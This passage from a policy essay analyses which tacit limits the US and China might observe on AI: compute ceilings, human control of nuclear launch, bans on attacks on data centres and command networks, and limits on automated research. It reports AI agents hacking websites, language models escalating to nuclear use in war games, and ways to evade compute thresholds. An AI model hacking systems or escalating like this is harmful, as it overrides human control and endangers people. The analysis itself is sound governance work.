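Only the draft treaty would ban any training. A developer in Europe or California may train a model of any size if it carries out the duties that come with it. An earlier paper, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also drafted a moratorium, borrowing from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. But no government has adopted a ceiling, so the legal precedents are for reporting when training reaches a certain amount of compute, not for stopping there.

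The largest models have already passed some of these numbers. According to Rahman, the research organisation Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4 and 6.6 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-5. Both are above the European threshold and below the Californian one. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported 3.3 × 10²⁴ for its V3 model, which is below the European threshold but more than three times the draft treaty's ceiling.

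The treaty would let people keep using existing models, but new ones would have to be smaller than models several companies have already trained. Such a retreat is harder to accept than a halt. Similarly, the UN negotiators in 1951 refused to withdraw to the 38th parallel because their army already held land north of it.

### Is a power of ten like a river?

Compute is a continuous scale, and nothing special happens to a model at the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. A rule allowing "some training" has the same weakness as one allowing "some gas". Even the roundness of the number depends on the unit. Researchers have sometimes measured compute in petaFLOP/s-days, the work that a machine performing 10¹⁵ operations a second does in a day, and in that unit the threshold is about 115,741. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that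 the governor vetoed, used money instead, with a threshold of $100 million in training costs.

Schelling's observation that negotiators often settle on round numbers and precedents also gives some support to a numerical ceiling. The 38th parallel was only a number on the continuous scale of latitude, but it became conspicuous because two governments had used it in 1945. Prior use by governments could make a compute threshold conspicuous too.

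However, laws and proposals now contain every power of ten from 10²² to 10²⁶, whereas nobody had divided Korea at the 37th or 39th parallel. With so many candidates, no number may stand out, just as none of the many crossroads did on the parachutists' map. If each government were equally likely to choose 10²⁴, 10²⁵ or 10²⁶, they would agree only a third of the time. Even if each had a 75% chance of choosing 10²⁵ and a 12.5% chance of choosing each of the others, they would agree only 59% of the time. Neither the American federal government nor China currently has a rule that uses the European or Californian number, so neither has much reason to expect the other to adopt one of them.

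If the two rivals observe different ceilings, one could mistake the other's restraint for cheating. Myerson warned of the same danger at borders. Suppose China stops at 10²⁵ FLOP and the United States at 10²⁶. If China learns of an American run at 5 × 10²⁵, it will conclude that the United States has no limit, although the Americans believe they are observing one. China would then have good reason to raise its own ceiling, so any limit that survived would probably be the higher one.

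The two sides could avoid choosing a number by agreeing that nobody should train a model with more compute than any model has used so far. This would resemble the line of contact in Korea, which did not require either army to retreat. Both armies knew where the front was, but the record for training compute is uncertain because developers do not always publish their figures.

The Chinese adviser Liu Chong works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with links to the Ministry of State Security. According to Choi (2026), a Beijing correspondent for the South Korean news agency Newspim, Liu argues that AI is developing too fast for anyone to draw a clear line between safe and dangerous. He prefers a system of responses that changes with the risk to an abstract "red line". Yet he also wants the two countries to develop shared criteria for when to slow or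 stop training, which a ceiling would determine. His approach would require a lot of discussion between them, so it offers little help with a tacit limit.

### A fixed ceiling permits more every year

A fixed ceiling on training compute would allow more capability every year as algorithms and training data improve, whereas the Yalu stayed in place throughout the Korean War. If the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of *g* each year, after *t* years a training run at the ceiling can reach a level that originally required *g*ᵗ times as much compute. The table shows how quickly this multiple grows.

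| Yearly improvement in efficiency | After one year | After two years | After three years | Time to gain a factor of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 | 4 | 8 | 3.3 years |
| 3 times | 3 | 9 | 27 | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | 6 | 36 | 216 | 1.3 years |

Estimates of the real rate vary widely. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That is an improvement of about 2.8 times a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3, so a sixfold improvement would be slightly above their range.

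DeepSeek-V3 offers a rough check on Ho's range. It appeared 21 months after GPT-4 and did better on many standard tests, with less than a sixth of GPT-4's estimated training compute. That implies a nearly threefold improvement in compute efficiency each year, close to the middle of the range. However, one pair of models is weak evidence, and GPT-4's compute figure is an estimate.

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold a year, rivals would have to lower the ceiling by a factor of ten roughly every two years to hold capability steady. The European Commission can change its threshold without the full approval of the European Parliament, but two rivals with only a tacit limit have no such procedure. Each would have to guess when the other would lower the ceiling and by how much, and a rival that lowered it alone would fall behind.

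Scher and colleagues recognise this problem, and their treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms. That would slow the drift, but such research is hard to detect because it can be done on a whiteboard. They propose to check compliance partly through interviews and whistleblowers, which hostile governments would find much harder to arrange than satellite photography.

A fixed ceiling also becomes more tempting to break over time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the compute used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months. If a country could keep up that pace, after two years at the ceiling it would be giving up models trained with 16 times as much compute as the ceiling allows. By contrast, an American commander in the Korean War had roughly the same reasons to bomb Manchuria in 1952 as in 1951.

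Developers can also use more compute after training, by having a model produce many answers and select the best, or reason for longer before it replies. The compute used to run a model is called inference compute. According to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10²⁴ in one that makes heavy use of inference compute. The figures are illustrative, but a gap of that size would let a developer stay under the European threshold while matching the capability of a model well above it. None of the thresholds Ansari reviews applies to inference compute.

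### What a rival could see

Rahman argues that nobody can hide a data centre big enough for frontier training, because satellites can photograph it and its power consumption reveals it. This makes it easier to monitor than software, which someone can copy onto a disk. But a rival that detected the data centre still wouldn't see what its computers were doing.

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed. If developers achieve 40% of that in practice, a data centre with 100,000 H100s can carry out 10²⁵ operations in about three days and 10²⁶ in about a month. An outside observer could tell that the data centre's owner was able to break either ceiling, but not whether it had done so, because it could have used the chips to answer customers' questions instead. In Korea, by contrast, everyone in An-tung would have known if American bombers had attacked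 the town.

Some training may also be harder to detect. Rahman concludes that developers could train large models on many small, scattered groups of chips, so large data centres might not account for all of a country's training. A company can also rent chips abroad, which a count of the data centres in its own country would miss. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that in November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries.

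Existing rules avoid the problem by relying on developers' own figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that none of the jurisdictions it examines has an independent technical way to check those figures or whether developers have disclosed every relevant run. Self-reporting may be good enough for a regulator who can fine a company for lying, but neither Washington nor Beijing would trust the other's unverified figures.

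The draft treaty shows how much verification a dependable ceiling might need. Governments would locate chips through supply-chain records, power monitoring, intelligence work and short-notice inspections. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored facility. At the speed assumed above, 16 chips would take about five years to reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to monitored chips. These measures might work if both governments accepted them, but they would amount to a formal treaty with an inspectorate rather than a tacit limit.

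### Both governments decline to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower frontier AI development, which he said would require cooperation with China. He also wanted to keep American restrictions on selling China the most advanced chips, and warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world.

The Chinese government rejected his argument two days later. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) quotes its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, as saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the governance of AI. The state newspaper China Daily noted that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI had backed Amodei, and called the proposal a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. That same day, according to The Straits Times'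 *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*, a Chinese standards body published a safety framework that described a tendency in AI towards "recursive self-improvement". Beijing therefore took at least one of Amodei's worries seriously, even though it rejected his proposal.

Trump was just as hostile, calling efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. After meeting Xi Jinping in Washington later that month, he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that he thought the United States was at least a year ahead of China and saw no reason to open up its work.

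Trump feared that a slowdown would cost the United States its lead. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said Beijing saw the calls for a slowdown as an attempt to make that lead permanent, according to enikos.gr's *Κίνα*, a Greek report of Su's interview with the Guardian. Either fear could be justified, depending on the terms. An equal ceiling low enough to bind both countries would make America's larger chip supply less useful. A slower pace combined with export controls, as Amodei proposed, would help preserve the American advantage.

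Both governments softened their language in November without agreeing to slow down. Xi met Trump again in Shenzhen on 19 November and called on both countries to coordinate on AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump said the next day that they would establish "joint guardrails". He did not say what these would limit, as KDLG's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) reports, and he promised to keep pushing for new data centres. At the Asia-Pacific summit that week, he had said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

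A few days earlier, an article in Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal, had gone further than either leader, warning that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. But jacquesthibs (2026) notes in *Trump on superintelligence* that the article does not call for slowing down, and that some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

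A conspicuous limit on training compute cannot help two governments that would both rather race. A government that expects to win an AI race is in much the same position as MacArthur at the 38th parallel in October 1950. If it also believes the winner will gain a decisive and permanent advantage, it has little reason to fear the rival's later retaliation. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, describes a milder version of this problem in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He says the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

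### What would have to change

First, both governments would have to see an unrestrained race as worse than a shared ceiling. A serious accident might persuade them, as might evidence that neither could control its most advanced systems. Warnings alone did not persuade them in 2026, even though some came from the heads of the companies building those systems.

Rival governments would also need control over the companies doing the training. Air crews in Korea were under military orders, but American developers are private firms, and the only federal compute rule they have faced lasted fifteen months. The small number of developers helps, as does some of their leaders' support for a slower pace. Other countries could also undermine the limit. Scher and colleagues expect that if the United States and China stopped without enforcing the limit elsewhere, the next closest country would catch up,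 probably within a couple of years.

Finally, one government would have to name a number. If Washington or Beijing publicly proposed 10²⁶ FLOP, that number would stand out from the other powers of ten because it would be the only one either rival had offered, like the hill that one parachutist had mentioned. The two governments already have a dialogue where one could propose it. Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's plans for the dialogue concerned testing advanced models before release and reporting serious incidents. He did not mention a limit on the size of models.

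## Could human control of nuclear weapons serve as a tacit limit on AI?

A rule that no machine may decide to use nuclear weapons would make a better tacit limit than a ceiling on training compute. The rule is absolute, the United States and China have both endorsed it, and neither has much reason to break it. Its main weakness is that neither government can see whether the other is complying. It is also narrow, because a government could rely on AI for everything that leads up to the decision and still obey the rule.

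### Where AI could enter nuclear command

Nuclear command consists of the people, procedures, sensors and networks through which a government controls its nuclear weapons and orders their use. A government could use AI at six points in this system.

| Step | What AI might do | Would a ban on machine decisions apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Pick out a missile launch in satellite and radar data | No |
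| Analysis | Estimate whether the launch is an attack and where the missiles will land | No |
| Planning | Match weapons to targets and revise the plan as events change | No |
| Advice | Rank a leader's options and predict how the enemy will respond | No |
| Decision | Order the use of nuclear weapons | Yes |
| Execution | Pass on the order and launch the missiles | Only if the machine could act without a human order |

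Some of these uses could make war less likely. CNAS (2024), an American security think tank, argues that AI could improve early warning and help a country's nuclear forces survive a first strike, which would strengthen deterrence. It also warns of automation bias, people's tendency to trust machines too much. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) describes further uses in maintenance and planning, but argues that some of the risks are inherent in machine learning.

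Warning and analysis can matter as much as the decision to launch. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. An officer who trusted the system more might have reported an attack to his superiors.

More accurate software could increase the risk of a mistaken launch. Suppose AI cut false alarms by 90%, but people trusted it so much that they launched missiles after 20% of the remaining false alarms instead of 1%. The risk would double, even though a person would still make every decision.

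### Why the line falls at the decision

A rule that no machine decides whether to use nuclear weapons differs in kind from the alternatives, whereas "limited AI support" is a matter of degree. If two governments allowed software that flags a possible launch, they would have to consider software that rates the launch as 97% likely to be an attack, and then software that also recommends a reply. There is no obvious point at which support becomes too much, just as there was no obvious amount of poison gas to allow.

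A ban on all AI in nuclear command would be absolute too. But warning systems have processed data automatically for decades, so the two sides would first have to agree on where ordinary software ends and AI begins.

A limit that leaves the launch decision to humans looks less clear on closer inspection. According to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”*, a human "in the loop" has traditionally checked and analysed the information from the command system, dealt with technical problems and made the launch decision. An official who has two minutes to approve a machine's recommendation does much less than that, but a government could still say a human was in the loop.

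Governments also use several competing terms for human control. A human "in the loop" usually must approve an action before it happens, while a human "on the loop" supervises the machine and can stop it. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, finds that states have not made clear what they mean by these terms, or by "human control" and "meaningful human control".

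Su and Chernavski (2025), in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, want governments to go beyond the "human in the loop" and set red lines for both the type and the extent of AI in nuclear systems. By Schelling's reasoning, rivals would find a line on type much more easily than one on extent, because "no AI in the launch system" is a recognisable rule, whereas they could argue about how much AI "only a little AI in the warning system" allows.

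### What the governments have said

The three Western nuclear powers pledged in 2022 to keep humans in control of their nuclear weapons. The United States made its pledge in the Nuclear Posture Review, its main public statement of nuclear policy. Britain promised in its defence AI strategy to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times. In a paper for that year's review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, both countries and France also promised to keep "human control and involvement".

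China joined the United States in a narrower statement when Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes this statement and the two governments' accounts of the September 2026 summit in Washington. The table shows their wording alongside Treasury Secretary Bessent's remarks after the Shenzhen meeting, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

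| Statement | Wording | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | A human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions | Warning, analysis and execution as well as the decision |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision only |
| Chinese account, September 2026 | "AI must be kept under human control" | All AI |
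| US account, September 2026 | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | Communication, not a limit on use |
| Bessent, November 2026 | AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" | Large operations, nuclear or not |

("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.)

The 2024 wording is the best candidate for a focal point. It is the only one that leaders of both countries affirmed together in the same words, and its scope is less open to dispute than that of the others. In 2026, before the autumn summits, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* still called it the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

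In September the Chinese account contained a general principle, and the American one included the announcement of the channel and a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" that was to meet by November. China's foreign ministry said the two militaries would also sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to CBS News. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel.

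On 20 November, the day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. He described the agreement in three ways: humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous in major military actions, and "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

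These are different rules. An armed drone that picks its own target would break the first but perhaps not the others. "Major" is also a matter of degree, and "involved" is a weaker requirement than "in control".

The Chinese version is less specific. Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), the state news agency's report of the meeting, presents Xi's call to keep AI under human control as his own view and does not list a rule on military AI among the two sides' agreements. The two men also use different names for the technology in the report, with Xi speaking of artificial intelligence and Trump of super intelligence.

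The omission does not prove that Bessent exaggerated, because official summit reports leave out a great deal. But China has more reason to feel bound by words its own government has published.

Trump's account was vaguer than Bessent's. He told NBC that he and Xi thought it would be good to have at least minimal limits. When NBC asked what the minimum was, he said they had not discussed definitions, as 張 reports in *特朗普：APEC之行意義重大 周五將白宮召開記者會*. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

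### Russia and the United Nations

Russia joined neither the Western pledges of 2022 nor the Lima statement. In 2024 it and North Korea were the only countries to vote against a UN General Assembly resolution on AI in the military domain. A year later the Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, and both Russia and the United States voted against it. A government can oppose such a resolution without wanting machines to launch its missiles, since it may object only to other countries telling it how to run its nuclear forces.

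Putin also came to Shenzhen, where he, Trump and Xi declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised to discuss nuclear risks but set no date, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration. Trump described the understanding on AI guardrails as between himself and Xi.

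The United States and China could observe a limit without Russia. But American nuclear forces also have to deter Russia, so a Russian system that launched missiles automatically would make it harder for the United States to keep to the limit.

### A breach that nobody can see

Nobody outside a nuclear command system can see which decisions its software makes, and a satellite photograph of a missile silo looks the same whether a person or a program controls the launch.

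Inspections would be hard to arrange. An inspector who understood a command system well enough to confirm that every launch needed a human order might also learn how to jam or deceive it, so both governments have good reason to keep inspectors out. Even if they let inspectors in, programmers could change the software as soon as the inspectors left.

Each government could offer weaker evidence by publishing its rules on who may order a launch, explaining its procedures to the other side's officers, or holding exercises in which human crews visibly pass on the orders. These steps would show that people can launch the weapons, but they wouldn't rule out that a machine could launch them too.

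During the Korean War, a government tempted to bomb across the Yalu had to consider how the enemy would respond. A government that secretly gave a machine control of its missiles might never face a response, because its rival might never find out. The limit on machine decisions will therefore last only if each government would observe it even when its rival could not detect a violation.

### Would a government want to break it?

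At present, probably neither power would let AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons. A head of government has little to gain by giving up the most important decision he could ever make. Lonergan writes that China sees AI as a risk to both the Communist Party's security and international security, which gives its leaders another reason to keep the decision for themselves.

The main military argument for letting a machine decide to launch is that a surprise attack could kill a country's leaders before they ordered retaliation. Let *a* be the yearly chance of such an attack and *V* the value of being sure to retaliate. Let *e* be the yearly chance that the machine launches by mistake and *C* the harm done by the war that follows. Handing over the decision makes sense only if *aV* is greater than *eC*. If the yearly chance is one in 10,000 for a surprise attack and one in 1,000 for a mistaken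 launch, sure retaliation would have to be worth more than ten times as much as avoiding an accidental nuclear war.

A machine could also deter an attack, which would make *V* larger. But it can only do so if the enemy knows about it, so a government that wanted this benefit would have to reveal that it had broken the rule. The government could instead authorise military officers to retaliate if they lost contact with its leaders, as Eisenhower did in the late 1950s. That has its own dangers, but people would still control the weapons.

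Experiments with language models give governments another reason to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons in human hands. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Models sometimes reduced the violence, but none gave in to its opponent. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance. Payne concludes that the nuclear taboo did not hold the models back.

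The results suggest that a model trained on human writing does not necessarily share the human convention against using nuclear weapons. They do not show what an AI system would do with real missiles, because the three models were playing a game in which nobody could die, and all are weaker than the best models of late 2026. The results matter more for advice than for the launch decision, because a president who asked such a model what to do and followed its advice would not have broken the pledge.

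### Does the pledge forbid only what nobody wanted to do?

If neither side wants to give a machine control of its nuclear weapons, each gives up nothing by promising not to. Similarly, American generals in Korea had little difficulty doing without atomic weapons at the front, where they saw few good targets. It was harder for them to refrain from attacking Manchuria. Human control of nuclear weapons will also be harder to maintain if a government comes to believe that people are too slow to respond to an attack.

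A state could decide to automate nuclear retaliation, since Soviet planners considered doing so during the Cold War. According to the journalist David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), they studied a fully automatic system and rejected it. They instead built Perimeter, which let a few officers in a deep bunker launch the missiles if the leadership had activated the system, sensors detected nuclear explosions and contact with the leaders had been lost.

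This history supports both sides of the argument. The Soviet Union kept people in the system without any pledge, which suggests that governments will protect human control for their own reasons. But some planners thought automatic retaliation was worth studying, so the pledge rules out a real option. The outside world did not learn about Perimeter until after the Cold War, so an automatic system might also have stayed hidden.

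Supporters of the pledge value it mainly for what might follow. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp argued for such a commitment before China agreed to it, and told War on the Rocks in 2026 that it was "a valuable first step". In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) sees a growing international consensus that AI must never replace human judgment in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch. Schelling thought the convention against using nuclear weapons grew stronger with each year that governments observed it, and the pledge could grow stronger in the same way.

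There is already a little evidence that the principle of human control can last. American and Chinese officials held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but according to the Asia Society report, this channel did not survive the change of American administration. The principle reappeared in 2026 under Trump, who had little interest in preserving Biden's policies. His officials might have arrived at it independently, but that would also support Schelling, since the rule would have been obvious enough for two very different administrations to find.

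However, the precedent does not automatically extend to every military use of AI. The rule "No machine decides on nuclear use" is clear partly because governments already treat nuclear weapons as a separate category, whereas no comparable boundary separates "major military actions" from lesser ones.

### AI attacks on command networks

Governments keep tighter control over their nuclear forces than over the private companies that develop AI. But an AI system can act without any government's order. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) mentions a case in which OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks online, hacked into websites including an Australian government portal. If an agent hacked into a nuclear command network, the country under attack might have only minutes to decide whether its rival had ordered the attack.

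In *Advancing human control of military AI* (Brookings, 2026), published shortly before the September summit, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai proposed ways to reduce this danger. Both had taken part in a dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have held since 2019. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* summarises their proposals.

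- Sisson argued that only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command or strategically important infrastructure.
- Jiang proposed red lines against AI deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems. He also wanted protection for critical infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare.
- Jiang called for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries could not use the same words to justify different amounts of machine autonomy.
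- Jiang also proposed a military hotline for AI incidents.

One advantage of a rule about cyberattacks over a rule about launch decisions is that the victim may detect the attack. But Sisson's rule would permit an attack that a human had authorised, and the victim can't easily tell whether a person ordered it. A country that found an intruder in its network would still not know whether its rival had broken the rule.

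A rule of "no attacks on nuclear command, whoever orders them" would be easier to check, and it would differ in kind from the alternatives, much as "no attacks across the Yalu" did. But each military may want to be able to disable the other's command system in a war, and each has reason to spy on that system in peacetime. An intruder who is only spying can look like one preparing an attack, so even this simpler rule would lead to disputes.

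Infrastructure is a weaker candidate for a tacit limit. Hospitals and power stations are recognisable, but "strategically important" is not a natural category, and one country might include ports or satellites that the other would leave out. The two governments would probably have to negotiate a list.

Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals. China handles AI in its foreign ministry's arms control department, and its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting in June 2026 that weapons should remain under human control. In Washington, several agencies share responsibility for AI and national security, which could make it harder for China to find an American official who can speak for the whole government.

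### The case for talking anyway

Lonergan does not regard the 2026 dialogue and channel as arms control, because they would not restrain either country's AI and include no means of verification or enforcement. She thinks it is more useful to judge them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that rivals take to make their actions more transparent and reduce the risk of accidental escalation. The Soviet Union and the United States adopted several such measures during the Cold War, including the 1963 hotline and a 1972 agreement on avoiding incidents at sea.

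By this standard, the channel has to help one government tell the other, before anyone retaliates, that an AI system has malfunctioned or that an intrusion is still under investigation. It does not have to prove that China's or America's missiles are under human control. Before he went to Shenzhen, Bessent similarly said the dialogue aimed to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to Business Standard.

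Schelling advised rivals to settle in advance who would send and receive messages in a crisis and on whose authority. The record so far is poor. Chinese officials refused to answer American calls when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University argues that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have agreed on a response, which may take days. An automated exchange of cyberattacks could be over by then.

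The right people would also have to attend the dialogue. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the delegations at the 2024 Geneva talks were mismatched because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. Discussing how much time a launch officer needs to question a computer's warning would require people who understand both the computers and the launch procedures, and both governments may hesitate to let them talk.

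Even if a government answers its rival's call, it may not believe that an attack on its command network was an accident, because a rival that had attacked deliberately would also have reason to call and say that. It is more likely to believe the call if the two countries have already used the channel for minor incidents and the explanations turned out to be true.

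## Which other limits on AI have been proposed, and would rivals recognise them?

Researchers and campaigners have proposed at least four other limits on AI: no attacks on the other side's data centres, no AI research without human direction, no superintelligence, and no AI that copies itself without permission. A ban on physical attacks would be the easiest for rivals to recognise, and the United States and China already seem to observe one. A ban on self-copying AI would suit both governments, but a company could break it by accident. Limits on automated research and superintelligence would be much harder to keep, because rivals could disagree about what counts as a breach and would struggle to detect one.

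### Data centres as a sanctuary

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, of the American research organisation RAND, argues that the United States and China should formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He wants Washington to make this an official doctrine. Data centres would then be a sanctuary, much as Manchuria was in the Korean War.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose almost the opposite. They expect a government to sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival gain total dominance, and they want to turn this danger into a system of deterrence. They call this system mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction. A government could start by secretly spoiling training runs, then move on to open cyberattacks and finally to physical attacks on data centres.

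A nuclear power deters an attack by threatening to retaliate, whereas under MAIM a government threatens to strike before its rival's project succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that MAIM's threat can therefore work even if the victim never learns who was responsible. They also think MAIM would make other limits enforceable, because wary rivals are unlikely to accept a voluntary halt unless they can detect and stop cheating.

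Sabotage is possible. Hendrycks and Khoja note that the largest data centres are hard to put underground and a few vulnerable suppliers make the best chips. Perrigo writes in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* that a 2025 report, which reached the White House, found the top data centres vulnerable to relatively cheap sabotage.

Critics doubt that a government would carry out the threat. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that people regard training a model as normal and firing missiles at a data centre as outrageous. The attacker would also take a huge risk, since American nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. After an attack, the victim might rebuild the data centre or move the work elsewhere. Mazarr adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites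 in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He fears that each side would watch the other so anxiously that a misreading could start a war.

Better defences could make this worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattacks, only the threat of missile attacks would be left.

A government might still attack if it expected to prevent more harm than it would suffer in retaliation. Let *p* be the chance that the rival's project would give it lasting dominance, *D* the harm this would do, *s* the chance that an attack would prevent it, and *W* the expected harm from retaliation. Attacking makes sense only if *spD* is greater than *W*. If *p* is 10% and *s* is 50%, dominance would have to be more than 20 times as bad as the retaliation. If *p* rises to 80%, it would have to be more than 2.5 times as bad. A limit on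 attacks is therefore weakest when one side thinks the other is about to win. Mazarr thinks neither government currently expects such a moment, and he predicts that superintelligence will arrive in many small, uneven steps.

The limit would be clearer for bombs than for software. Both sides would recognise a missile strike, but a training run can fail because of enemy code or an ordinary bug. Espionage makes the limit even less clear. A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, counted the theft of a model as an attack because it narrows the rival's lead. CNAS (2026) recommends that the United States prepare to steal the technology if China is first to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most kinds of work. Governments are unlikely to give up spying, so a limit of "no physical attacks" is much more likely to hold than one of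 "no interference".

CNAS also wants American officials to rehearse intervening to keep China from reaching AGI, so that they can work out when and how they might do it. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, turned this into a proposal for military strikes. Chinese officials could easily read CNAS's recommendation the same way. China had similar trouble interpreting American statements in 1950, when Truman and other prominent Americans contradicted each other about attacking it.

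War would strain the limit more than peacetime does. *Clouds of war*, from the United Nations disarmament research institute UNIDIR, describes how civilian and military cloud services increasingly share facilities. It is also unsettled whether the data in them could itself be a lawful military target. In a war over Taiwan, an American commander might learn that a Chinese data centre was helping to direct the invasion fleet. A rule against attacking the other side's homeland would be more familiar, and it would protect data centres there without anyone having to decide which were military.

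The two proposals also call for different kinds of data centre. Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse and protect its AI infrastructure so that an attack would achieve little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience. Hendrycks and Khoja want AI projects to stay visible and vulnerable. Resilience would probably do more to prevent attacks, but hiding chips would make almost every other limit on AI harder to check.

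In Korea, restraint and threats worked together, since a Chinese air offensive against UN troops would almost certainly have ended the sanctuary in Manchuria. A similar sanctuary for data centres would need an equally clear trigger for ending it.

### When does a laboratory stop directing its own research?

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest "intelligence recursion" as the trigger, meaning fully autonomous AI research and development. Today's AI-assisted research would not count. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that "AGI" is too vague to serve as a red line, but they think a rival would clearly be justified in acting if a huge fleet of AI systems were designing the next generation by themselves. Scher and colleagues would go further and prohibit any research that advances towards superintelligence, whether people or machines do it.

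AI companies have a strong reason to resist a limit on recursion, the use of AI to help build smarter AI. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, most of the leading companies are planning for it. They quote Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who wrote that because AI can help in this way, a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

"No research without human direction" sounds like a difference in kind because it separates some human direction from none, but a laboratory can reduce human direction gradually and gain most of the advantage before reaching zero. Suppose AI does its part of the work 50 times as fast as people would, and that people and AI take turns. If people keep a share *h* of the work, research speeds up by a factor of 1/(*h* + (1 − *h*)/50).

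| Share of the work left to people | Speed-up | Research done in three months, at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 6 months |
| 25% | 4 times | 11 months |
| 10% | 8 times | 2 years |
| 1% | 34 times | 8 years |
| None | 50 times | 12.5 years |

These figures are illustrative, and real gains would be smaller because experiments also take time and chips. But they show why "none" is a poor place to draw the line. A laboratory that left people 1% of the work would get two-thirds of the full speed-up and could still truthfully say that people were involved.

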